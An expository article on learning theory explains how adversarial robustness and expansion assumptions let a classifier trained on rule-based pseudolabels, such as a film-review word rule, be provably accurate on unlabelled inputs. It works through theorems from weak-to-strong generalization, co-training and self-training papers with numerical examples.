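# Adversarial robustness and label transfer: when a robust classifier is right on inputs far from its labelled data

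## Labelled, covered and uncovered inputs

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Engineers usually fit a classifier to labelled examples and then apply it to unlabelled ones. Standard learning theory gives guarantees when both sets of examples come from the same distribution. Often they do not, because labels exist only for some recognisable part of the inputs and the classifier has to work on the rest as well. Label transfer occurs when a classifier trained only on labels from that part also gives correct answers on the rest. One proposed explanation is adversarial robustness, which means giving the same answer when an input changes slightly.

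The problem is common in weak supervision, which replaces hand-made labels with simple rules or the output of a weaker model. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen et al., 2020) gives the example of an analyst who wants to find interviews with Bernie Sanders in a corpus of cable news. She can write a function that searches the captions for his name. Finding the name is strong evidence of an interview, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because presenters rarely repeat a guest's name after introducing him. So the function outputs a label when it finds the name and abstains otherwise. Such rules are designed to be precise but incomplete, and they leave much of the data unlabelled.

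### The film-review rule

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work with an even cruder rule. The task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. If a review contains the word "incredible", the rule labels it positive; if it contains "horrible", negative; otherwise the rule gives no label. (Assume for simplicity that no review contains both words.)

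Pseudolabels are labels that come from a rule or a weaker model, and they may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer who did not enjoy the film describes watching it as "an incredible burden", and the rule labels the review positive. The rule will make this mistake every time it is applied to that review, so the usual theory of noisy labels, in which chance flips some fraction of correct labels, fits the situation badly.

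The rule splits all possible reviews into a covered region S, which holds the reviews that have a pseudolabel, and an uncovered region T, which holds the rest. The true label is y, the pseudolabel is ỹ and the classifier is f. For any labelling g, err(f, g | U) is the probability that f and g give different labels to an input drawn at random from the region U. The training disagreement, err(f, ỹ | S), is the share of covered reviews on which the classifier disagrees with its training labels. The true error is err(f, y | S) on the covered region and err(f, y | T) on the uncovered one. The error rate of the pseudolabels among the covered inputs of a class is α, which the theory assumes is below one half.

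Training can reduce only the training disagreement. What the user wants is low true error, above all on T. (All of these are probabilities over the whole population of reviews. Getting from a finite training sample to the population is a separate step, for which standard tools exist.)

The classifier may be more accurate on S than the pseudolabels it learned from, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. It may also do well on T, which is label transfer, or "coverage expansion" in their terms. Other researchers have adopted both terms. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses them for language models, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies them, with the same notation, to outlining cell nuclei in brain images.

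Neither effect is automatic. A bag-of-words classifier, for example, ignores word order, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can fit the film-review rule with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. The model then copies the rule exactly, so training disagreement is zero and the model is perfect by the training objective. But every uncovered review gets a score of zero, and the model gives them all whichever label a tie produces.

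The paper's experiment also used the same pseudolabels to train a linear classifier on sentence embeddings instead of bags of words. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained language network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A linear classifier cannot easily single out one word from these numbers. On reviews the rule didn't cover, it correctly classified about 86% of the negative ones and 75% of the positive ones, whereas the bag-of-words model classified them all as negative.

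When the researchers trained a bag-of-words model on true labels, it classified 85% of test reviews correctly, so the format does allow a good set of weights. However, training on the pseudolabels does not favour those weights over the ones that copy the rule. Low training disagreement therefore cannot by itself explain label transfer, since the model that copies the rule has the lowest training disagreement possible.

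### Why reweighting the data does not help

Importance weighting is a standard statistical remedy for training data that do not match the target population, meaning the inputs the classifier will be used on. It multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the example's probability in the target population to its probability in the training data. If long reviews make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the target population, the loss on each long training review is multiplied by four.

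Importance weighting works only if the training data include examples of every kind of input in the target distribution. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a medical dataset with no women, which no weighting of the men can repair. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that when the training distribution covers everything in the target distribution, the weighted training loss equals the true expected loss for every classifier. They also prove that when the target distribution extends further, the weighted loss is strictly too low for every classifier, because it omits the loss on the uncovered part.

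The film-review problem is an extreme case because S and T share no reviews. If the target is the uncovered region alone, every covered review has probability zero in it, so every training example gets weight zero. The weighted loss is then zero for every classifier and cannot be used to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

Fang and colleagues also test a toy problem in which red and blue points are spread over a grid of four squares and the training data comes from only the left two. Importance weighting still performed well in one version of the task but failed completely in another. Their own method succeeded in both, but it used a small set of labelled validation points, one in each square, including the two missing from the training data. In the film-review setting, no review in T is labelled. If label transfer happens there, something other than extra labels or importance weighting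 has to connect the two regions.

### A guarantee that writes off the uncovered region

Existing theory of weak supervision lacked that connection. In Fu and colleagues' pipeline, a statistical "label model" combines the votes of several rules into a probability for each possible label, and a second model trains on the result. Their theorem bounds the second model's true error by the sum of two terms. The first is the second model's disagreement with the labels it trained on. The second measures how far the label model's probabilities, which depend only on the votes, are from those someone would assign after reading the whole input.

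Lang and colleagues work out the second term for the film-review rule. They assume that the two classes are equally common, that the rule covers both equally often, and that α is the same for both. They also assume, generously, that the label model is as good as it can be. The true label is certain given the text, so the correct probabilities are 1 and 0, and the gap for a review is the sum of the differences over the two labels:

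| Kind of review | Share of all reviews | Label model's probability for the true label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, pseudolabel right | P(S)(1 − α) | 1 − α | 2α |
| Covered, pseudolabel wrong | P(S)α | α | 2(1 − α) |
| Uncovered | P(T) | ½ | 1 |

Multiply each gap by its share, add up, and the result is

P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T).

This calculation gives a lower limit on the bound of Fu and colleagues, because it omits the first term, and including that term could only make the bound larger.

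Suppose the rule covers 30% of reviews and is wrong on a tenth of those. The covered reviews contribute 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 0.11 to the bound and the uncovered reviews contribute their full 0.7, so the classifier is guaranteed to err on at most about 81% of reviews. Tossing a coin for every review would give an error of 50%, and following the rule where it applies and tossing a coin elsewhere would give 38%. Even on the covered reviews, the bound allows an error of 0.36, compared with 0.1 for the pseudolabels. Since 4α(1 − α) exceeds α whenever α is below three quarters, the bound cannot account for pseudolabel correction in that range. It cannot account for label transfer either, because it counts every uncovered review as a mistake.

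No guarantee that uses only training disagreement, coverage and α can be much better than this one, because it would also have to hold for a classifier that copies the rule on S and gives the wrong answer to every review in T. That classifier has zero training disagreement, and with the numbers above its true error is 0.03 + 0.70 = 73%. A theory that does better has to use some further property that real classifiers have and this one lacks.

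Some earlier work avoids the difficulty by making an assumption. Lang and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Ratner and colleagues that assumes the true label is independent of the text once the pseudolabel is known. If that were so, the text would carry no information about the true label beyond the pseudolabel, and there would be no point in training a classifier on it.

### Small changes and robustness

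The further property concerns small changes to an input. Each input x has a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that one allowed small change can reach. For photographs, N(x) might contain every image that differs from x by at most 8 brightness steps at each pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For reviews, it might contain every fluent paraphrase. One neighbour of the "incredible burden" review calls watching the film simply "a burden" and is uncovered. Another calls it "a horrible burden", and the rule labels it correctly. The theory permits any symmetric choice of neighbourhood, meaning that if x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′.

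A classifier f is adversarially robust at x if it gives every input in N(x) the same label as x. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, r(f, x) is the probability that f labels a random neighbour of x differently from x, so robustness at x means r(f, x) = 0. The word "adversarial" refers to an imagined opponent who searches the whole neighbourhood for a change that flips the label. A single such change breaks robustness at x, however rare such changes are. Let ρ be the share of inputs in the region being considered at which f is not robust.

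The definition doesn't use the true label, so anyone with the classifier and some unlabelled reviews can look for failures of robustness in T. They would need labels to look for true errors.

In label transfer, the task stays the same and the region of interest has no labels to retrain on. Two other lines of research also combine robustness with transfer, but they involve new tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, reuse the internal features of a robust image classifier for new tasks that have their own labels. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, transfer robustness from one network to another, so that a model for a new task resists small perturbations without computationally intensive training for that purpose. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) discusses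 both effects together as transfer learning.

A robust classifier can still be inaccurate. A function that classifies every review as positive is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about half of them. Training would rule it out, though, because it also disagrees with the pseudolabels on roughly half of the covered reviews. The bag-of-words model that copies the rule agrees with every pseudolabel but is not robust. It classifies an uncovered review containing "a wonderful film" as negative, and a paraphrase containing "an incredible film" as positive.

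The argument for label transfer combines the two requirements. If a classifier is robust, and small changes link uncovered inputs to covered inputs of the same class, its mistakes on uncovered inputs must reappear on covered ones, where most pseudolabels contradict them. Such a classifier can therefore be wrong on only a small share of the uncovered region if its training disagreement is low.

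## From an uncovered input to a labelled neighbour

If a classifier wrongly labels the "wonderful film" review negative and is robust there, it must also label the "incredible film" paraphrase negative, which contradicts the paraphrase's pseudolabel. But a thousand misclassified reviews could share a single covered paraphrase and produce only one such disagreement. To bound the error, Lang and colleagues have to assume that this sharing is limited.

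### Cross-set expansion

The argument applies to each class separately. Among the positive reviews, S₁ is the set of covered ones and T₁ is the set of uncovered ones. Within S₁, G is the set of reviews that the rule labels correctly and B is the set it labels wrongly, so B makes up a share α of S₁. The training disagreement on S₁ is d = err(f, ỹ | S₁).

For any group of reviews U, let N(U) be the set of all reviews that are neighbours of at least one member of U. The uncovered reviews expand to G with factor c if every group U that holds more than a share q of T₁ satisfies

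P(N(U) | G) ≥ c · P(U | T₁).

This condition is called cross-set expansion. With c = 0.5, any group that holds 6% of the uncovered positive reviews must have paraphrases that make up at least 3% of G. The condition compares shares, not counts, so the covered region can be much smaller than the uncovered one, as in the film-review experiment, where the rule covered only 6% of all reviews. The factor c cannot exceed 1 if T₁ itself counts as one of the groups, because N(T₁) cannot contain more than all of G.

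The threshold q keeps small groups from determining c. A few odd reviews may have no fluent paraphrase that uses the word "incredible", and without q a single such review would reduce c to zero.

The theorem requires expansion only from groups that could be the robust mistakes of some classifier in the family being trained, meaning its mistakes at inputs where it is robust. A linear classifier on sentence embeddings, for instance, can be wrong only on groups that a flat boundary cuts off. Requiring expansion from every large group would be much more demanding, because a set of 10,000 reviews has 2^10,000 subsets. The proof uses only one group, the robust mistakes of the classifier that training returns, but the condition has to include the others because nobody knows in advance which classifier that will be.

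### The proof and the bound

Let U be the set of robust mistakes in T₁. Pick any review x′ in U, and any neighbour x of it that lies in G. Then

f(x) = f(x′) ≠ y(x′) = y(x) = ỹ(x).

The first equality holds because f is robust at x′, and the inequality holds because f misclassifies x′. Both reviews are positive, so y(x′) = y(x), and the pseudolabel is right at x because x is in G. So f disagrees with the pseudolabel at x, and likewise at every review in G that neighbours U.

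Since G makes up a share 1 − α of S₁, these disagreements alone give

d ≥ (1 − α) · P(N(U) | G).

If U holds more than a share q of T₁, expansion applies to it and d ≥ c(1 − α) · P(U | T₁), so U can hold at most d/(c(1 − α)) of the uncovered positive reviews. If U holds a share q or less, then q is itself the limit. The only mistakes left to count are the ones at which f is not robust, and they make up at most ρ, the share of T₁ where robustness fails. Adding the two parts gives

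err(f, y | T₁) ≤ ρ + max(q, d/(c(1 − α))).

This is Theorem B.3 in the paper's appendix. The bound counts every failure of robustness in T₁ as an error, even though the classifier may well be right at many of those reviews. Dividing d by c accounts for mistakes that share neighbours and so cause fewer disagreements. The 1 − α is there because only neighbours with correct pseudolabels reveal a mistake.

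For a clean case, let the pseudolabels be perfect, so that α = 0, and take c = 0.5, q = 0.01, ρ = 0.05 and d = 0.03. (The paper assumes that α is above zero and below one half, but this proof needs only that it is below one.) The bound is

0.05 + max(0.01, 0.03/0.5) = 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11.

Suppose there are 1,000 covered positive reviews and 10,000 uncovered ones, and the classifier disagrees with 30 of the 1,000 pseudolabels. If it made more than 600 robust mistakes on the uncovered reviews, those mistakes would have more than 30 covered neighbours, and the classifier would disagree with the pseudolabels of all those neighbours. So it makes at most 600 robust mistakes. Another 500 uncovered reviews may be mistakes that robustness does not constrain, which brings the maximum to 1,100, or 11% of the uncovered reviews. Once the constants are known, this calculation uses no labels from the uncovered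 region.

Several features of the proof are easy to miss:

- It needs robustness only at uncovered inputs. A classifier that is fragile all over S₁ still qualifies.
- It has no explicit condition that neighbours belong to the same class. G contains only positive reviews, so a negative neighbour simply contributes nothing to N(U) within G. The price appears in ρ instead. Where inputs of different classes are neighbours, no classifier can be both correct and robust.
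- It works for any division of the inputs into parts with a single true label each. Long and short positive reviews could have separate values of c, α and ρ, which may give a tighter result than one pooled value.

The quantity d is the disagreement among truly positive reviews, but an engineer without true labels can measure only the disagreement over the whole covered region. If each class makes up the same share of S as of T, and the classes have the same c and α, then averaging over classes gives a bound for the whole uncovered region in terms of that measurable disagreement. This adds at most q to the bound, because max(q, a) never exceeds q + a. The clean example would then give 0.12 instead of 0.11. Estimating c and α still requires at least a few true labels.

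The bag-of-words classifier that copies the rule has zero disagreement but can be wrong on every uncovered positive review. This doesn't contradict Theorem B.3, because the classifier is not robust. If 98% of uncovered positive reviews have a paraphrase containing "incredible", ρ is at least 0.98 and the bound is nearly 1. The bound is just as useless on the negative reviews, even though the same classifier may be right everywhere in the uncovered region. Robustness can therefore help guarantee that a classifier is accurate, but a classifier that isn't robust may still be accurate.

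### What wrong pseudolabels do to the bound

Now let the rule be wrong on a fifth of the covered positive reviews, so α = 0.2, and suppose the student is perfect on S₁. (A "student" is a classifier trained on pseudolabels.) It disagrees with every wrong pseudolabel and with no right one, which makes d = 0.2. With the other values unchanged, Theorem B.3 gives

0.05 + 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55.

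This is a poor guarantee for a student that has made no errors on the covered reviews, because the formula includes only the amount of disagreement. It doesn't distinguish disagreement with a correct pseudolabel, which is evidence of a mistake, from disagreement with a wrong one, which may well be a correction. Theorem B.3 must hold even if all 200 disagreements in a covered set of 1,000 fall on the 800 correctly labelled reviews. They would then make up a quarter of G, which at c = 0.5 could be the whole neighbourhood of half of T₁.

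If we knew that the student made no errors on S₁, the same argument would give a much tighter bound. A group of robust mistakes larger than q would force errors on G, and there are none, so the error on T₁ would be at most ρ + q = 0.06. The whole gap between 0.06 and 0.55 comes from not knowing which pseudolabels are wrong.

Theorem 4.2 closes part of that gap by also assuming that the uncovered reviews expand to B. Let V be the uncovered positive reviews that the classifier gets right and at which it is robust. If V's share of T₁ is more than q, the share of B made up of V's neighbours must be at least c times V's share of T₁. Groups of uncovered reviews then have a roughly proportionate number of neighbours among the wrongly labelled reviews as well as the rightly labelled ones.

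The new step mirrors the old one. If x′ is in V and x is a neighbour of it in B, robustness means f gives x the same answer as x′, which is correct. The pseudolabel of x is wrong, so f disagrees with it. Correct answers in the uncovered region therefore also cause disagreements, but harmless ones. Subtracting these from the total leaves less disagreement to attribute to mistakes.

Go back to the counts, with 800 reviews in G, 200 in B and c = 0.5. Let u be the share of T₁ that consists of robust mistakes. Since the classifier is robust on 95% of T₁, the robust correct answers make up 0.95 − u. The mistakes force at least 0.5 × u × 800 = 400u disagreements in G, and the correct answers force at least 0.5 × (0.95 − u) × 200 = 95 − 100u disagreements in B. The student has 200 disagreements in all, so

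95 + 300u ≤ 200,

and u is at most 0.35. Adding the 0.05 for failures of robustness gives 0.40, down from 0.55. With symbols in place of numbers, the same calculation leads to Theorem 4.2, in which

err(f, y | T₁) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ + max(q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))).

The formula subtracts cα from d to account for the harmless disagreement, but it also divides by 1 − 2α, so the bound grows without limit as α approaches one half. Dividing by 1 − 2α also increases the multiplier on ρ, the term for robustness failures, from 1.33 at α = 0.2 to 3 at α = 0.4.

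For the student that is perfect on S₁, with α = 0.2, ρ = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the two theorems give the following limits on the error in T₁:

| Expansion factor c | Theorem B.3 | Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

(At c = 1 the proof supports 0.07. The theorem as stated is slightly looser, because it applies the larger multiplier on ρ even when q decides the maximum.)

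Better expansion improves the bound in Theorem B.3 much less, because even at c = 1 that bound counts every correction as a possible mistake. At c = 1, Theorem 4.2 shows that nearly all of the disagreement must be correction. At c = 0.5, it accounts for only about half of the corrections in this way, and the error bound of 0.40 is not much better than a coin toss. In this example, the guarantees are useful only when c is well above one half.

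Lang and colleagues also prove a version with different expansion factors for G and B. Keeping the factor for G at 0.5 and raising the one for B to 0.8 lowers the limit from 0.40 to 0.26. Surprisingly, then, it helps if uncovered inputs have many neighbours with wrong labels, because a good student can be identified by its disagreement with those labels.

Theorem 4.2 has a qualifying condition on the classifier that Theorem B.3 lacks:

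d + ρ < c(1 − q − α).

The condition rules out a classifier that is robustly wrong on nearly all of T₁. For such a classifier, V is too small for expansion to apply, so the subtraction fails. Its mistakes would force a disagreement of at least c(1 − α)(1 − ρ − q), and a classifier that meets the condition has less than that. In the example with c = 0.5, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.395, which allows d to reach about 0.34. At c = 0.3 the right-hand side falls to 0.237, and even the student that is perfect on S₁ fails the condition, because its d and ρ add up to 0.25.

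The extra assumption also affects training. If robust correct answers cause disagreements in B and robust mistakes cause disagreements in G, then a classifier that is robust on most of T₁ must disagree with some pseudolabels whatever it answers. The minimum disagreement is cα(1 − ρ), or 9.5% in the example at c = 0.5. Under these conditions, a student with zero disagreement has given up robustness to fit the rule's errors, and it cannot be robust on 95% of the uncovered reviews.

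Neither formula contains the coverage P(S), but Lang and colleagues note that it enters indirectly. A rule that covers more reviews gives each uncovered review more possible neighbours, which tends to raise c, but the added labels may be worse, which raises α. For example, extending the film-review rule to label every review containing "good" as positive would cover far more reviews but mislabel reviews that call a film "not good". Lang and colleagues do not expect a fixed relationship between coverage and error, and they cite earlier experiments that found no consistent trade-off.

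### The same argument inside the covered region

Pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate on covered inputs than the labels it learned from, follows from the same kind of step but doesn't involve the uncovered region. A student that correctly classifies a review in G, and is robust there, must also correctly classify that review's neighbours in B, whatever their pseudolabels. For example, if a robust student correctly classifies "a horrible burden", which has the right pseudolabel, it also correctly classifies the neighbouring "an incredible burden", which has the wrong one.

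To see what this buys, let s be the share of B that the student classifies correctly. Every such review lowers the student's error below that of the rule, and every such review is also a disagreement. Writing both quantities as shares of S₁,

err(f, y | S₁) = (mistakes in G) + α(1 − s),

d ≥ (mistakes in G) + αs,

and subtracting gives err(f, y | S₁) ≤ d + α(1 − 2s). With s = 0 this is the trivial limit d + α. The student is sure to be more accurate than its pseudolabels once s exceeds d/(2α).

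Expansion supplies a lower limit on s. The assumption now is that large groups of robust correct answers in G have neighbours that make up at least c times their share of B. (This c concerns neighbours within the covered region, and its value may differ from the factor for uncovered reviews.) Let ρ_S be the share of S₁ at which the classifier is not robust. Theorem B.1 then gives

err(f, y | S₁) ≤ (d − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ_S)/(1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

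It applies when the classifier disagrees with the pseudolabel or fails to be robust on at most a share 1 − q − α of S₁. That keeps the group of robust correct answers in G large enough to expand. (In the preprint, one line of this step multiplies by 1 − α where it should divide, but the conclusion holds anyway as long as q is above zero.)

Theorem 4.1, the version in the main text, is simpler and weaker:

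err(f, y | S₁) ≤ (2α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ_S + d + α(1 − 3c/2).

It requires that q be below ¾(1 − 2α) and that the share of S₁ with a disagreement or a failure of robustness be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

For the student that is perfect on S₁, with α = d = 0.2, ρ_S = 0.05 and c = 0.8, Theorem B.1 limits the error on the covered reviews to 0.125, compared with the rule's 0.2. Theorem 4.1, which simplifies this bound, gives 0.193 and so loses nearly all of the improvement. At c = 0.5, Theorem B.1 gives 0.24, which does not guarantee any correction. Its bound equals the rule's error when c is about 0.62.

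The published version of the paper adds a proposition about student classifiers that can copy their pseudolabels. If the family of classifiers includes one that reproduces every pseudolabel on S, that classifier labels a review in G differently from any neighbour it has in B, so it is not robust at either. Any review in G where it is robust therefore has no neighbours in B, and Lang and colleagues conclude that the expansion condition of Theorem 4.1 fails. However, groups below the threshold q do not have to expand, so the condition can still hold if the copying classifier is robust almost nowhere in G. In that case the classifier fails the theorem's condition on classifiers, so the theorem gives it no guarantee either way.

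The choice of model affects these bounds even though it does not appear in them explicitly. A richer family can fit the pseudolabels more closely, which lowers d, but it also contains more possible sets of mistakes, and the worst of them may expand poorly.

### Co-training

The argument has a precursor in co-training, a method for data in which each example has two separate descriptions, or "views". Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, analysed the method and tested it on web pages, where one view is the words on the page and the other is the words in the links that point to it. Each view has its own classifier, and each classifier supplies labels for the other to learn from.

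Suppose the pseudolabel depends only on the page's words and the student's input contains only the link words. A page's neighbours are all pages with the same link words. Two neighbours may have no words in common on the page itself, but the student receives the same input for both and so gives the same answer. It is therefore perfectly robust without any special training, and ρ = 0.

Blum and Mitchell's analysis also assumed that the two views are independent given the true class. Among sports pages, say, the link words would then tell you nothing further about the page's words. It follows that any set of link words has the same frequency among covered sports pages as among uncovered ones, and the same frequency where the pseudolabel is right as where it is wrong. If the student is wrong on 10% of the uncovered sports pages, the neighbours of those pages make up exactly 10% of G. Lang and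 colleagues use this to show that the setting has c = 1 and q = 0. Theorem 4.2 then reduces to

err(f, y | T₁) ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α),

which is Blum and Mitchell's result. Theorem B.1 reduces to the same expression for the covered pages.

In this special case, the result also follows from a direct calculation. Let e be the student's error rate on the class. By independence, e is the same on correctly and wrongly pseudolabelled pages. The student disagrees with the pseudolabel when the student is wrong and the pseudolabel is right, which happens on a share e(1 − α) of pages. It also disagrees when it is right and the pseudolabel is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − e)α. So d ≥ α + (1 − 2α)e, and solving for e gives the bound. If 20% of pseudolabels are wrong and the disagreement is 26%, the student's error is at most 0.06/0.6 = 10%, on both covered and uncovered pages.

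Independence is a strong assumption, however. In the film-review problem, the views would be the rule's two words and the rest of the text, and enthusiastic reviewers presumably write "incredible" more often than lukewarm ones. Suppose that lukewarm reviews make up 40% of the uncovered positive reviews but only 10% of G, and that neighbours share all their text apart from the rule's words. The lukewarm group's neighbours then make up at most 10% of G, so c is at most 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. With correct pseudolabels and a disagreement of 0.03, the term for robust mistakes is at least 0.12, compared with 0.03 under independence.

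Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker expansion assumption on the data. They proved that expansion is sufficient for co-training to succeed when the learning algorithm for each view is strong enough, and that to some extent it is also necessary. Under independence, one round of labelling can be enough, because each group of uncovered examples already has its full share of covered neighbours. Under expansion alone, the two classifiers may have to take turns, with each round adding labelled examples for the next.

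Balcan and colleagues kept the two views, and with them the perfect robustness that comes from a classifier seeing only one. They analysed the effect of noise in the data only heuristically. Lang and colleagues describe their own condition as similar to this earlier one. What they add is an explicit α for errors in the pseudolabels, an explicit ρ for failures of robustness, and neighbourhoods that do not require two views. The ρ can still demand a great deal, because a single label-changing neighbour is enough to count a review as a failure. (A version of the theorems for classifiers that are robust only on average relaxes this.)

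### Inputs without a labelled neighbour

All of these bounds on the uncovered region rely on a single step from an uncovered input to a covered neighbour. Suppose the rule labelled only reviews written in English and the uncovered region held reviews in French. No paraphrase changes the language of a review, so no uncovered review would have a covered neighbour. A classifier could then get every English review right and every French review wrong while being perfectly robust on both. The factor c would be zero, so the theorems would give no useful bound on the error on French reviews.

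Partial gaps raise the error limit in proportion to their size. If 30% of the uncovered positive reviews have no neighbour in G, and the clean example's limit of 0.11 holds for the other 70%, the limit for the whole of T₁ is 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.11 ≈ 0.38. This calculation counts every review without a neighbour as an error, as the older bound of Fu and colleagues did, although a real classifier may do well on them.

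A covered neighbour also does not help if its pseudolabel is wrong. For example, the only covered paraphrases of a group of sarcastic reviews might say "incredible" and therefore be pseudolabelled "positive". A classifier that robustly labels the whole group positive would be wrong on every review but still agree with the pseudolabels of all those paraphrases. Expansion to G rules out large groups of this kind, but it is an assumption.

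How many inputs are within one small change of a labelled input depends on what counts as small. A single paraphrase can add the word "incredible" to many favourable reviews. But if a small change to a photograph means at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, one change usually can't turn a picture of one cat into a picture of another, because the two differ by much more than that. An uncovered photograph may then be many small changes away from the nearest labelled one. To show that the classifier is right on that photograph, an argument has to follow a chain of neighbouring inputs, and the classifier has to be robust to each change along the chain.

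## Inputs many steps away from any label

An argument that follows a single chain of inputs fails if the classifier is not robust at even one link, because its answer can change there and the label at one end then no longer constrains the answer at the other. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) instead reason about whole groups of inputs in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. In a well-connected class, a large group of misclassified inputs has a large border, and the classifier cannot be robust along that border.

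### Wrong on almost nothing or almost everything

A class has within-class expansion with factor h > 1 if every group holding up to half of the class has a neighbourhood at least h times the group's size. If that would exceed the whole class, the neighbourhood only has to be the whole class. The neighbourhood includes the group itself and counts only inputs of the same class. With h = 1.5, a group that holds 10% of the class has at least another 5% of the class just outside it. The condition does not involve labels or coverage.

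If a classifier f is not robust on a share ρ of the class, with ρ below one half, the rest of the class consists of U, the inputs where f is robust and wrong, and V, the inputs where it is robust and right. No input in U neighbours an input in V, because robustness would make f give both the same answer, and since they have the same true label, f could not be wrong on one and right on the other. So within the class, f is not robust at any input that borders U.

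Since U and V do not overlap, at least one of them holds no more than half of the class. If it is U, expansion gives

(h − 1) · P(U) ≤ P(N(U)) − P(U) ≤ ρ,

so U holds at most ρ/(h − 1) of the class. Counting every non-robust input as a mistake too, f is wrong on at most

ρ/(h − 1) + ρ = hρ/(h − 1)

of the class. If V is the smaller group, the same steps show that f is right on at most hρ/(h − 1).

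With h = 1.5 and ρ = 0.02, that share is 6%, so the classifier is either wrong on at most 6% of the class or right on at most 6% of it. If it were right on 30%, it would be robustly right on at least 28%, and that group's border would have to be at least 14% of the class, but only 2% is available.

Labels are now needed only to decide between the two cases. Suppose the covered inputs make up a tenth of the class, a tenth of their pseudolabels are wrong, and f disagrees with the pseudolabels on another tenth. Then f is right on at least 80% of the covered inputs, which is 8% of the class. Because this exceeds 6%, it rules out the case where f is mostly wrong, so f is wrong on at most 6% of the class. Even if all those mistakes fall in the uncovered region, they make up less than 7% of it.

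The final limit does not include the pseudolabels' errors, unlike the one-step bounds, which rise with both α and the training disagreement. But the covered region has to be large enough for the argument to work. The film-review rule covers only 6% of reviews. If it covered 6% of each class, and α and d were again 0.1, f would be guaranteed to be right on only 4.8% of the class, and ρ would have to be below 1.6%.

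The proof can also start at the labels and work outwards. Suppose the labels establish that f is right on 7% of the class. Removing the 2% where f may not be robust leaves at least 5% where it is both right and robust. The neighbourhood of that 5% holds at least 7.5% of the class, and removing the same 2% leaves at least 5.5% right and robust. The next three rounds give 6.25%, 7.4% and 9.1%, and the tenth round exceeds 50%. At that point U holds less than half of the class, so it can hold at most 4%. The losses don't accumulate because each round removes the same 2% of inputs. If f is right and robust on only 3% at the start, the first round guarantees only 4.5 − 2 = 2.5%, and the argument goes no further.

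### Classes without names

Wei and colleagues also prove a version that uses no labels. They choose the classifier with the smallest non-robust share among those that assign every possible label to enough of the inputs. Each label's share of the inputs must be more than max(2/(h − 1), 2) times the classifier's non-robust share. Without this condition, they could choose a classifier that gives every input the same label, because its non-robust share is zero.

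They then assume that the correct labelling is itself non-robust on less than a share μ of inputs, which is their form of separation, and that every true class holds more than max(2/(h − 1), 2) · μ of the inputs. Under these conditions, their Theorem 3.6 gives

error ≤ max(h/(h − 1), 2) · μ,

where the error is what remains after matching the predicted labels to the true ones in the best possible way. For h = 1.5 and μ = 0.02, every class must hold more than 8% of the inputs, and the error is again at most 6%.

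The matching is necessary because unlabelled photographs don't show which group of animals is called "cat". The proof shows that each predicted label must be given to most of the robust inputs of some true class. Two labels cannot both be given to most of the same class's robust inputs, and there are as many labels as classes, so each label matches exactly one class. A few true labels would then be enough to name the groups.

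### Five steps or seventy-eight

Whether real classes expand is a separate matter, but for one kind of class the factor can be calculated. In Wei and colleagues' main example, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with covariance I/d. Its standard deviation is 1/√d in every direction, and a typical point is at a distance of about 1 from the centre. The classifier has to give a constant answer within a radius of 1/(2√d) around a point. Two points are neighbours if these balls overlap, so neighbours can be up to 1/√d apart. (If f is robust at both points, it gives each the same answer as a point in the overlap. The proof above therefore still works.)

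One step is thus one standard deviation. To find h, one needs the group that grows least, and by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality this is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A half-space with a share p of the class ends Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, and one step moves the cut outwards by one, so the share becomes

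Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1).

At p = 0.5 this is 0.84, which is 1.68 times p. Smaller half-spaces grow by a larger factor, so the class has within-class expansion with h = 1.5. Successive steps from 1% of the class reach at least 9%, 37%, 75%, 95% and 99.6% of it.

It is surprising that almost the whole class is within five steps of any 1% of it, because two of its members are typically about 78 steps apart. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 numbers, and two points drawn at random from the cloud are then about √2 apart, or √2 × √3072 ≈ 78 steps.

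A single point holds no share of the class. A ball around one typical point contains practically none of the class at a radius of 70 steps, 1% at about 76 and 99% at about 80, because in high dimensions nearly all the other points are at nearly the same distance. Most of the 78 steps are therefore needed to get from one point to the first 1%, and the figure of five covers only the distance after that. A half-space with 1% of the class is also a vast region. Shifting a typical point about 2.3 standard deviations in one direction, with every other coordinate unchanged, moves it into that region, but not to a particular point chosen in advance.

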